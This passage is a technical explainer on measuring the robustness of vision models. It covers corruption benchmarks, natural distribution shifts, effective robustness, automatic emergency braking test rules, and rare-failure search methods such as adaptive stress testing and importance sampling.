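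Motion blur replaces each pixel with the average of $L$ pixels along a line, where $L$ equals the object's speed across the image multiplied by the exposure time. A road sign that crosses the frame at 600 pixels per second smears over 15 pixels during an exposure of 1/40 second.

### From 75 error rates to one score

A network tested on ImageNet-C has 75 error rates, and Hendrycks and Dietterich condense them in two steps. For one corruption $c$, they add up the network's error rates $E^f_{s,c}$ over the five severity levels $s$ and divide by the same sum for a reference network. Their reference is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The result is the corruption error:

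$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a model's average error over the 15 corruptions, after dividing its error on each corruption by AlexNet's. This division stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. A lower score is better, and AlexNet scores 100%.

The relative corruption error measures how much accuracy the network loses. It subtracts the error rate on clean pictures at every level:

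$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

Suppose a network and the reference have these error rates under fog:

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 24% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 265 |
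| Reference | 43.5% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 88% | 92% | 390 |

The corruption error is $265/390$, or 67.9%. The relative corruption error is

$$\frac{265 - 5\times 24}{390 - 5\times 43.5} = \frac{145}{172.5} = 84.1\%.$$

The two figures differ because the network was already better than the reference on clean pictures. In fog, its error rate is 25 points lower than the reference's on average, but 19.5 of those points were already there on clean pictures. The other 5.5 come from losing less accuracy in the fog. The corruption error counts all 25 points, while the relative version counts only the 5.5.

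On the real benchmark, the two measures can give opposite results. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%, so it made fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged pictures but lost slightly more accuracy between clean pictures and damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Some other designs did better on both measures, including ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, which had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

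That conclusion is a little harsh, because the relative measure, like a permitted drop, can favour a less accurate network. If a corruption were so strong that both networks could only guess among the 1,000 classes, both would have an error rate of 99.9%. ResNet-50's error would have risen by 76.0 points and AlexNet's by 56.4, giving ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 135% even though the two performed equally badly. A tester should report the clean error alongside both scores.

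The choice of reference also determines how much weight each corruption gets in the mCE. If the reference has an error rate of 50% on brightened pictures and 90% on noisy ones, lowering the tested model's error rate by one point lowers its corruption error by 2.0 points for brightness but only 1.1 for noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any reference can be used, even one that is always wrong, which turns the mCE into a plain average error rate. Since the reference's weights aren't chosen for a particular product, it would make more sense for the sign camera to weight the plain error rates by how often the camera encounters each condition.

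Error rates on still pictures also don't show how often a model changes its answer between nearly identical frames. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion set, ImageNet-P, to measure this. It contains short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the picture gradually changed in size, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its answer between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. A sign-reading camera with that fault could read a sign correctly and then misread it a fraction of a second later.

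### When mild damage does more harm than strong damage

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and answer in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them from four families. All are open-weight and, at 4 to 30 billion parameters, small by current standards. The test uses 42 corruptions at three levels each and seven on-or-off changes, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The main averages cover nine models, excluding two variants that reason at length before answering.

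One set of questions, MMBench, depends heavily on what is in the picture. These are some of the losses on its 869 questions:

| Change to the picture | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 20 | 0.3 (Qwen models), 0.6 (InternVL models) |
| Darkening to a tenth of the brightness | 1.6 |
| Glass blur at the lowest level | 8.1 |
| Turning upside down | 10.3 |
| Elastic distortion at the highest level | 23 to 29, depending on the model |
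| Upsampling at the highest level | 26 to 34, depending on the model |

Mild glass blur reduced accuracy about five times as much as darkening did, even though the darkened pictures look much worse to a person. The 1.6-point loss reported for darkening may be too low, because it is hard to reconcile with the 4.0-point loss the paper reports for the Qwen models alone. But even a 4.0-point loss is well below the loss from glass blur.

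Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe a change looks to people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for these models. They suspect this is because most of the models cut a picture into small square patches, and moving or rearranging pixels may disturb the patches more than changing the brightness does. The pattern of losses fits this idea, but they did not test it by comparing models with and without patches.

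Some of the mismatch may come from the corruption software. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels and smooths the result, and on average it did the most harm at its lowest level and the least at its highest. In the published settings, only the width of the smoothing changes between levels. If the amount of shuffling stays the same, a higher level smooths away more of the scrambling and could well make the image easier to recognize. Upsampling is listed as interpolation by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6, and enlargement alone should matter little to a model that resizes its input anyway. But if the software then crops the enlarged picture to its original frame, a factor of 6 leaves only 1/36 of the scene, and most of the 34-point loss would reflect missing content.

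A tester cannot assume that a model that passes at a high severity level will pass at a lower one. Saxena and colleagues counted how often a model lost more accuracy at one level than at the next level up. This happened in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from academic subjects. Many of these reversals are probably due to chance, because most losses were tiny and a difference of a single question was enough to count.

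Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without pictures to judge how serious a loss in accuracy is. Visual gain is the accuracy with clean pictures minus the accuracy with none. The smallest Qwen model scored 88.4% on MMBench with pictures and 40.2% without, a visual gain of 48.2 points. On MMMU-Pro it scored 31.5% and 24.4%, a gain of only 7.1 points. Strong elastic distortion lowered accuracy by 25.8 points on MMBench and 7.4 on MMMU-Pro. Although the MMMU-Pro loss was smaller, it was 104% of the visual gain, so the model did no better with distorted pictures than with none. Both the gain and the loss on MMMU-Pro are uncertain because the sample had only 532 questions.

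They also report the worst-case drop, which is the largest loss in any of the 133 settings. On MMBench it ranged from 26.3 to 33.9 points, although between 64% and 90% of the mild settings lowered each model's score by a point or less. An average over all the settings would hide those large losses. The name "worst-case" is slightly misleading, since the measure covers only the listed settings and an attacker could cause a larger drop. The maximum of 133 noisy measurements also tends to be too high, which hardly matters for a loss of 30 points but could matter for the losses of 5.6 points on MMMU-Pro.

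### Corruptions that models have already seen

The rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions was easy to follow when networks learned from ImageNet's curated photographs. Newer models often train on hundreds of millions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models have already seen ImageNet-C's corruptions, so a high score may reflect familiarity with them. This is a form of contamination, which means that the training data include the test material or something very similar.

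Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web pictures, and easily found examples that resemble each family of ImageNet-C corruptions. This shows the corruptions are in the training data, but not that they caused the high scores. A stronger test would train the same model with and without the corrupted pictures and compare the scores.

To get a test that web-trained models are unlikely to have seen, Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions, each with five levels:

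- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with other photographs of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, slightly bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

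They applied these to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave 131,040 pictures. They then tested 58 models. For comparison, 19 people in a darkened booth each classified 600 pictures. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
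| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

The best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and did far better on the other three. The best single model averaged 67.5% across all six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. A few years earlier, people had done much better than models on similar tests.

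The models reached these scores by processing the images differently from people. At the highest level, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the models were using what remained of the background. The models also made different mistakes from people. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means that a model and a person fail on exactly the same pictures, agreement reached only about 0.45.

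Li and colleagues accept that these distortions are highly artificial. A camera that reads road signs, for example, will never record a stop sign redrawn in vertical strokes. But they argue that the training data of web-trained models probably already includes every realistic corruption, so only an artificial one can still be new to these models. They use new distortions to stand in for the unexpected inputs a model will receive after release.

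This reply is useful to a researcher who wants to know how well models generalize, but less useful to someone buying a camera. The buyer needs to know how well the camera reads signs in fog, whether or not it learned to do so from a million foggy pictures. LAION-C is more relevant to conditions that the test plan doesn't anticipate. Even there, it helps only if models that cope with mosaics also cope with problems such as a cracked lens, which the experiments don't test. Its results also partly repeat those of the older benchmark. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so they put about 83% of all pairs of models in the same order.

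### Common mistakes

Testers often add simulated damage after the picture has been shrunk for the network, although rain, blur and sensor noise affect the full-size picture. Suppose the camera's picture is 1,792 pixels wide and the network's input is 224, an eightfold reduction. If the software averages each block of 8×8 pixels into one, noise of 24 brightness steps that is independent from pixel to pixel shrinks to 3. Adding 24 steps of noise after resizing therefore makes the noise eight times too strong. Similarly, blur that is eight pixels wide at the sensor should be one pixel wide at the input. Testers should add damage after resizing if that is when it occurs in practice, as when a small picture is compressed before transmission. Picture size also matters for benchmarks, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2018 that results on pictures of 32×32 pixels did not predict robustness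 on larger ones.

Uncalibrated severity levels are harder to notice because their numbers look like measurements. In the figures from Becker and colleagues, elastic distortion changes pixel values less at level 5 than at level 1, and frost at level 1 changes them far more than defocus blur at level 5. The "high" level of Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench has a standard deviation of 0.10, which falls between levels 1 and 2 on ImageNet-C's scale. The finding that vision-language models tolerate severe noise therefore depends partly on counting this modest level as severe.

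Borrowing severity labels from another benchmark makes this worse. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) blurred 100 pictures and described the strength as roughly level 2 in ImageNet-C. The blur had a nominal standard deviation of 2 pixels, but Erol calculated it within a window only 5 pixels wide, which cut off the tails and reduced the actual standard deviation to about 1.3 pixels. Reporting the measured change in the picture would have been safer. Researchers can also calibrate by difficulty, as Li and colleagues did when they set their strongest level so that either people or a standard model could only guess.

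A corruption can also destroy or change the correct answer, and the test then counts sensible answers as errors. Becker and colleagues warn that the usual detection benchmarks leave the labelled boxes where they were when elastic distortion moves the objects. A detector that finds an object in its new place can lose credit. The on-off changes in VLM-RobustBench probably have the same problem. Inverting the colours lowered the MMBench score by 10.1 points, but it also changes the correct answer to a question about the colour of a car. Mirroring likewise changes the correct answers to questions about left and right.

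One way to check whether damaged pictures are still recognizable is to ask people to label them. Li and colleagues also trained a large model on more than 336,000 pictures with their distortions to see how much information was left. Training raised its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those pictures still contained plenty of information. On the strongest stickers, it reached only 14.3%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A low score at that level is weak evidence of how robust a model is, because almost nothing was left to recognize.

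Finally, an average can hide a large drop in accuracy at high severity. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, tested a small network that identifies crop diseases from photographs, using five corruptions at five severity levels. Its accuracy on clean images was 99.57%. Under JPEG compression it averaged 97.9% over the first four levels but fell to 67.8% at the fifth, for an overall average of 91.9%. Under noise, accuracy fell from 97.1% at level 2 to 20.2% at level 5, and under brightening it fell from 90.2% at level 1 to 23.9% at level 5. Averaging the compression and brightening results together would give 74%, which is a poor summary of either.

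Mandal and colleagues attribute the weakness to their training photographs, which they took under controlled lighting. A farmer using a phone in full sun may therefore run into the brightness problem soon. To judge how soon, a tester would have to measure the brightness of such photographs and match it to a test level, which is possible only if the results list every corruption at every level.

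## Testing on photographs and scenes from changed real conditions

Testers can collect new photographs from a season, place or camera that the training data didn't cover, instead of damaging old ones with software. Any fog in a natural shift like this was there when the photograph was taken. But many things may change at once, and the right interpretation of a drop in accuracy depends on how the testers chose the pictures.

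### What each collection changes

ImageNet-V2 differs the least from the original ImageNet. Its makers repeated the procedure that produced ImageNet and obtained 10,000 new photographs of the same 1,000 classes, but models are still less accurate on them. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an image model that learned from unlabelled pictures. With a simple classifier trained on top, the model scores 88.4% on ImageNet's own validation photographs and 81.4% on ImageNet-V2. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets.

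ObjectNet shows objects from different viewpoints, at random rotations and in varied scenes, so a model can't rely on chairs standing upright in dining rooms. DINOv3 scores 79.0% on it. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2% for a model that labels pictures by matching them to written class names, which is more than the 85.4% it gets on ImageNet. The higher score doesn't show that the shift is harmless, because only 113 ObjectNet classes overlap with ImageNet's, and choosing among 113 labels is easier than choosing among 1,000. A fair comparison would use the model's ImageNet accuracy on the same 113 classes.

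A newer test, *Stranger Things* (2026), examines only the effect of nearby objects. It compares accuracy on objects with and without their typical neighbours. The gap is 23.9 points for a classifier built on DINOv3, 21.5 for one built on DINOv2 and 19.3 for one built on the original DINO. Each version was trained on more images than the last, so more data alone didn't close the gap. Pasting objects into other scenes while training the classifier narrowed DINOv3's gap to 6.0 points.

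ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. Its makers downloaded labelled pictures from Flickr and other sites and kept those that ResNet-50 got wrong. A buyer can't use a model's score on it to estimate how often the model will fail, because nobody knows how common such pictures are. The score also depends heavily on which model was used to select the pictures. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing, and that above that level each extra point of clean accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

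Large models now score close to the maximum on the set, but small ones don't. The largest version of the Perception Encoder scores 92.6% and the smallest 62.4%, although their clean accuracies are only 7 points apart. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) reports an average of 27% across the models it tested, all of which have about 300 million parameters or fewer. A car's computer may only have room for a model of that size.

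WILDS is a collection of datasets that hold out whole hospitals, regions or cameras for testing. One of them, iWildCam, contains photographs of wild animals from motion-triggered cameras, and its test set includes cameras at new sites. A random split would put the same tree stump in the training and test pictures, and a model could learn which animals usually appear near it. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports 66.3% accuracy on iWildCam for a classifier built on a standard vision transformer. That figure alone doesn't show how much accuracy drops at a new site, because some pictures, such as those of blurred animals at night, are hard to classify even at familiar sites. Testers should report accuracy at familiar and new sites side by side.

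For driving, the ACDC dataset has street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. Researchers use it to test models trained on Cityscapes, which has similar scenes in good conditions. The models have to label every pixel with a class such as road, car or person.

The newest general-purpose models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material, though the evidence comes from visual puzzles. In *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the ordinary puzzles and 80.6% on a set meant to differ from them, and Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%. Neither model was trained on the ordinary puzzles for this test, so the lower scores may only mean that the second set is harder.

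### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better under a shift too. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Among the 78 models with ordinary training, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00). A new training method can therefore raise the score on a shifted test just by improving clean accuracy.

To separate the two effects, they defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy expected from its clean score:

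$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

The function $\beta$ comes from the ordinary models. Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy $p$ to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fitted a straight line.

Suppose that for ordinary sign classifiers, the odds of a correct answer fall to a third at night. A classifier that is right 90% of the time by day has odds of 9 to 1, so its expected odds at night are 3 to 1, or 75%. Two cameras might then compare as follows:

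| | Clean accuracy | Expected at night | Actual at night | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 98% | 94.2% | 95% | 0.8 points |
| Camera B | 90% | 75% | 85% | 10 points |

Camera A reads more signs at night, but the worse camera gets the better score, as it does with a permitted drop. Effective robustness is meant for researchers who want to know whether a method adds anything beyond general accuracy. They also need relative robustness, which Taori and colleagues define as the change in accuracy on the shifted data when a method is applied to the same model. On sets of neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less than expected for models with their clean accuracy, but on average they still did worse on these frames than the same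 models without that training.

The gains on ImageNet-V2 were small. One large model trained on 300 million extra pictures was expected to lose 8.6 points but lost 7.5, an effective robustness of 1.1 points. Another model trained on the same pictures had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. Five years later, DINOv3 lost 7.0 points, not much less than the first model.

Object detectors have moved further from the old trend. A detector built on DINOv3 scores 66.4 mean average precision on COCO-O, which covers six kinds of changed image, and 65.6 on the standard COCO set. Its reported effective robustness is 36.8 points, which means its COCO-O score is that far above the roughly 29.6 expected from its COCO score.

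Readers have to check which formula a paper uses for "effective robustness." *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. By that ratio, camera A scores 0.97 and camera B 0.94, which reverses their order.

### Do synthetic corruptions predict real shifts?

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes mostly doesn't carry over to natural shifts. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. They reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but none was consistent. One exception was a model trained with two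 kinds of synthetic alteration, which had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

A correlation would be hard to detect on ImageNet-V2, though. The models lie so close to the fitted line that there is little effective robustness to predict, and an accuracy of 75% on 10,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The photographs also aren't noticeably foggier or noisier than ImageNet's, so there is no obvious reason why coping with fog should help. The result is good evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness, but it doesn't settle whether performance in simulated fog predicts performance in real fog.

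A year later, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that the choice of corruptions matters. They measured how much training on each of 40 corruptions protected a model against the others. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of protection into six categories, including blurs, colour distortions and spatial changes. From these categories they generated thousands of random benchmarks, and they tested 21 models on them. For each benchmark, they correlated the models' drops in accuracy with their drops on five natural test sets.

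Benchmarks with three corruptions from each of the six categories had an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for those with three corruptions from each of only two categories. ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P averaged 0.65 to 0.70. Balanced selections predicted slightly better on average, but on ImageNet-V2 the two older benchmarks had higher correlations, at 0.86 and 0.92 against 0.79.

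The correlation is 0.24 in one paper and about 0.9 in another, probably mainly because they measure different things. Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy, without subtracting the loss expected from the clean score. If better models lose less accuracy on every test, raw losses will correlate even when corruption tests add no information beyond clean accuracy. They write that their models had comparable clean accuracy, but the models ranged from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so I expect clean accuracy explains part of the result.

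Newer models show the same pattern. The three strongest models in *DINOv3*'s comparison score between 81.4% and 81.6% on ImageNet-V2, but their corruption errors are 19.6%, 22.7% and 30.0%. Across the nine models in that comparison with a corruption score, accuracy on ObjectNet correlates more strongly with clean accuracy (0.88) than with corruption error (−0.72). With clean accuracy held constant, the correlation with corruption error shrinks to about −0.3, though nine models are too few to give that figure much weight.

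Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared simulated weather with real weather. They took models trained on Cityscapes and scored them on ACDC and on Cityscapes pictures with 15 corruptions at severity level 3. The correlation between the average corruption score and the ACDC score was 0.759. For individual conditions it varied widely:

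| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues' results for fog and night contradict their conclusion that researchers don't need to photograph shifted conditions. The standard brightness corruption makes pictures brighter, so it imitates night poorly, and the standard fog corruption ignores distance. Simulated frost predicted results in real fog better than simulated fog did, which suggests that a corruption's name doesn't reliably show which real condition it best predicts. The scores are also not adjusted for general accuracy, which may account for some of the 0.759. *DispBench* (2025) extends the finding to estimating motion between video frames, calling this a safe assumption even though no comparable real test set existed for that task.

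Even a perfect correlation would only rank the models correctly. The buyer of a sign-reading camera still wouldn't know whether the best model reads 95% or 60% of signs in fog. Corruption tests are good enough to eliminate weak candidates early, but deciding whether a model passes requires testing it in real fog.

### Pedestrian braking tests in daylight and darkness

On a test track, a crew can repeat the same scene by day and by night, so a difference in the results comes from the light. The US rule on automatic emergency braking, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, uses this method with a mannequin as the pedestrian. It defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux on the road surface and darkness as at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. In the dark, the crew tests the car once with low beams and once with high beams.

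| Scenario | Car's speed (km/h) | Pedestrian's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right, to the middle of the car's path | 10–60 | 5 | Daylight and dark |
| Adult crosses from the right, nearer the car's edge | 10–60 | 5 | Daylight |
| Adult crosses from the left | 10–60 | 8 | Daylight |
| Child steps out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | 5 | Daylight |
| Adult stands in the road, facing away | 10–55 | 0 | Daylight and dark |
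| Adult walks ahead of the car | 10–65 | 5 | Daylight and dark |

To pass, the car must warn the driver and brake automatically without touching the mannequin. At 60 km/h, a car that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs 23 metres to stop, so the system has to start braking at least that far away. The crew can pick any speed in the range, which makes it harder for a maker to tune the system to a few known test points. Two further tests check for unnecessary braking. At 80 km/h, the car must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or for a gap between two parked cars.

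The rule also requires a dry road and clean sensors, and it includes no tests in rain, snow, fog or smoke, or while driving towards a low sun. It doesn't cover dusk or street-lit roads either, because their light falls between the two levels it tests. Driving Vision News describes a rating programme with nearly the opposite gap, in which most night tests use street lights and only one doesn't. A maker who wants evidence about fog has to stage separate tests, and should measure visibility as carefully as the US rule measures light.

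Carrier Management (2024) quoted the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as saying that pedestrian braking systems weren't performing well in the dark. NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models still found trouble in low light and at high speed. In a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency gave this as a reason to delay the mandate. Despite the title, the extension is a proposal and open to public comment. If adopted, it will move the deadline for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031.

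Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That figure doesn't show that those systems could pass the rule's tests in the dark. The law firm Nelson Mullins reports in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that a court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025.

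### Choosing between synthetic, collected and staged tests

| Test | Cost | Control | Realism | Label quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software corruptions | Very low | High | Good for some conditions, poor for fog and night | Good, unless the damage moves or hides the object |
| Generated pictures | Low | Moderate | Uncertain | Depends on an automatic or human check |
| Collected photographs | High | Low | High | Depends on what people can make out |
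| Staged track runs | Highest per trial | High | High, apart from the mannequins | Excellent, since the crew placed the object |

The main weakness of collected photographs is that the collectors can't control everything that varies. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a face dataset that deliberately pairs older women with younger men. The collectors can choose age and sex, but they can't guarantee that skin tone and other attributes stay balanced. For the sign camera, photographing the same signs from the same positions on clear and foggy days would remove much of this problem. It would also help with labeling, because a person who can't read a sign in the foggy photograph can look at the clear one.

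Generated pictures are a newer option. Sivakumar and colleagues used a language model to rewrite captions, an image generator to draw the results, and an object detector to check that the labelled object was present. Three rounds of changes took 1.68 minutes of computing per picture, so 10,000 pictures would take 280 hours. The method finds difficult scenes with little effort, but it also produces scenes that no camera would encounter, such as a dragonfly "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets". The detector can also make mistakes, and it rejects pictures in which it can't find the labelled object, which may be the cases a tester needs.

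Track time limits how much a crew can stage. If a run takes ten minutes, the 300 failure-free runs needed to put the error rate below 1% take 50 hours. The pedestrian scenarios above make 12 combinations when low and high beams are counted separately, so 300 runs of each would take 600 hours. A maker can save most of that time by using software to choose among candidate models, then using collected photographs to find the conditions where the chosen model is weak. The crew can then spend its track time on those conditions and on measurements, such as detection distance, that collected photographs rarely support.

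## Searching for rare inputs that cause failures

Testing on collected photographs or on a track reveals weaknesses under conditions that the tester already suspects or often meets. It will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million journeys. Simulators can run far more tests, but randomly chosen scenes are nearly all uneventful.

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent run, a tester who sees $k$ failures in $n$ runs estimates $p$ as $k/n$. The standard error, as a fraction of $p$, is

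$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Estimating a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. If the system fails once in a million runs, that requires about 100 million runs. At ten seconds per run, the test would take 32 years on one computer or 12 days on 1,000 computers. A smaller test could easily mislead, because 100,000 runs have a 90% chance of containing no failures.

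### Changing the scene but not the right answer

Testers also have to recognize failures, and labelling millions of scenes by hand to do so is expensive. Metamorphic testing avoids most of that work. The tester records the system's answer to a scene, changes the scene in a way that shouldn't change the correct answer, and runs the system again. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. A carmaker could therefore test its sign-recognition camera on unlabelled video from its whole fleet.

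DeepTest, a tool that Tian, Pei, Jana and Ray published in 2018, applied this idea to networks that steer a car from camera images. It altered road images by adding rain, fog or blur, among other changes, and compared the steering angles before and after. Slightly different angles can all keep a car in its lane, so the tool allowed deviation in proportion to the network's error on unaltered images. It flagged thousands of inconsistent steering angles in three networks that had done well in a public competition.

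The method only detects inconsistency, so a network that always steers straight ahead would pass every test. The tester also has to be right about what should stay the same. A car should slow down in dense fog, for example, so a test that required an unchanged speed would count good driving as a failure.

### Finding groups of inputs with high error rates

A list of a thousand misread signs is hard to act on until somebody notices a pattern, such as that most of the signs were behind branches. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues automated the search for such patterns. They run a classifier on labelled pictures that it didn't train on, and convert each picture into a list of numbers with CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in the same mathematical space. For each class, they fit a flat boundary between the pictures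 the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Pictures far from the boundary on the misclassified side are typical of the failure, and the captions furthest out on that side describe it.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on a classifier with a deliberate flaw. They trained it to tell old faces from young ones on pictures in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the pictures that the method flagged as likely errors. In another experiment, they removed most pictures of one animal or object from each of 20 broad classes, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The top-ranked caption named that animal or object in 80% of the classes.

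Rare failures are harder to find this way, because fitting the boundary takes many errors. On a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary network was 93% accurate and made too few mistakes to demonstrate the method easily. Jain and colleagues therefore used a weaker network trained on a fifth of the data, which had trouble with white cats on grass and with black dogs. The method can help a tester find a group that makes up 1% of the pictures, but it is of little use if the test set contains only two examples of the group.

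### Searching for the likeliest path to a failure

A simulator can create examples that no test set contains. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm controls everything around the system, such as a pedestrian's steps and the noise in a sensor, and looks for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in a failure. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the situation at that moment, the algorithm maximizes

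$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

over all sequences that end in a failure. It usually does this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Each step costs the program more reward the less likely the disturbance is, and a run that ends safely brings a further penalty that grows with the distance from failure. The penalty tells the program when it is getting closer.

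Suppose a car in a simulation hits a pedestrian after one enormous sensor error, which has a probability of 1 in a million. The car also hits the pedestrian if the pedestrian hesitates (5%), then hurries (5%), while the sensor reading is slightly off (2%). That combination has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so it is 50 times as likely as the enormous error and much more important to fix.

Without a penalty for unlikely events, the search can return failures that hardly matter. In one experiment in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) had a program control the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test. They gave it 20 points for every crash it caused, however improbably those vehicles behaved. In one crash, three of them cooperated to box the car in, which real drivers seldom do.

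Adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure but doesn't estimate how often the system fails, since thousands of less likely failures may together be more probable than the one it finds. Multilevel splitting, one of several rare-event methods listed in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022), can estimate the failure rate. The tester runs 1,000 simulations, keeps the 100 that came closest to a crash, restarts from those with fresh random events until there are 1,000 again, and repeats. If one run in ten gets through each stage, six stages reach events with a probability of one in a million. In the ideal case, these 6,000 runs give a standard error of about 23%. Random testing would need about 19 million runs to match that. The ideal case requires a good measure of how close a run is to a crash. If the car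 crashes because it failed to detect a pedestrian, the runs that looked closest to a crash at an early stage may be the wrong ones to keep.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling also estimates the failure rate, by drawing dangerous scenes more often than they occur and giving each failure less weight in return. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The tester draws $n$ scenes from $q$ and calculates

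$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

A failure in a scene that is 500 times as common in the test as on the road therefore counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ is above zero for every possible failure.

In the following invented example, the sign camera fails only when the sun is low or there is snow on the sign.

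| Condition | Real share $p$ | Failure rate | Test share $q$ | Weight $p/q$ | Failures in 1,000 tests | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun behind the sign | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | 0.002 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Snow on the sign | 0.01% | 100% | 25% | 0.0004 | 250 | 0.1 |
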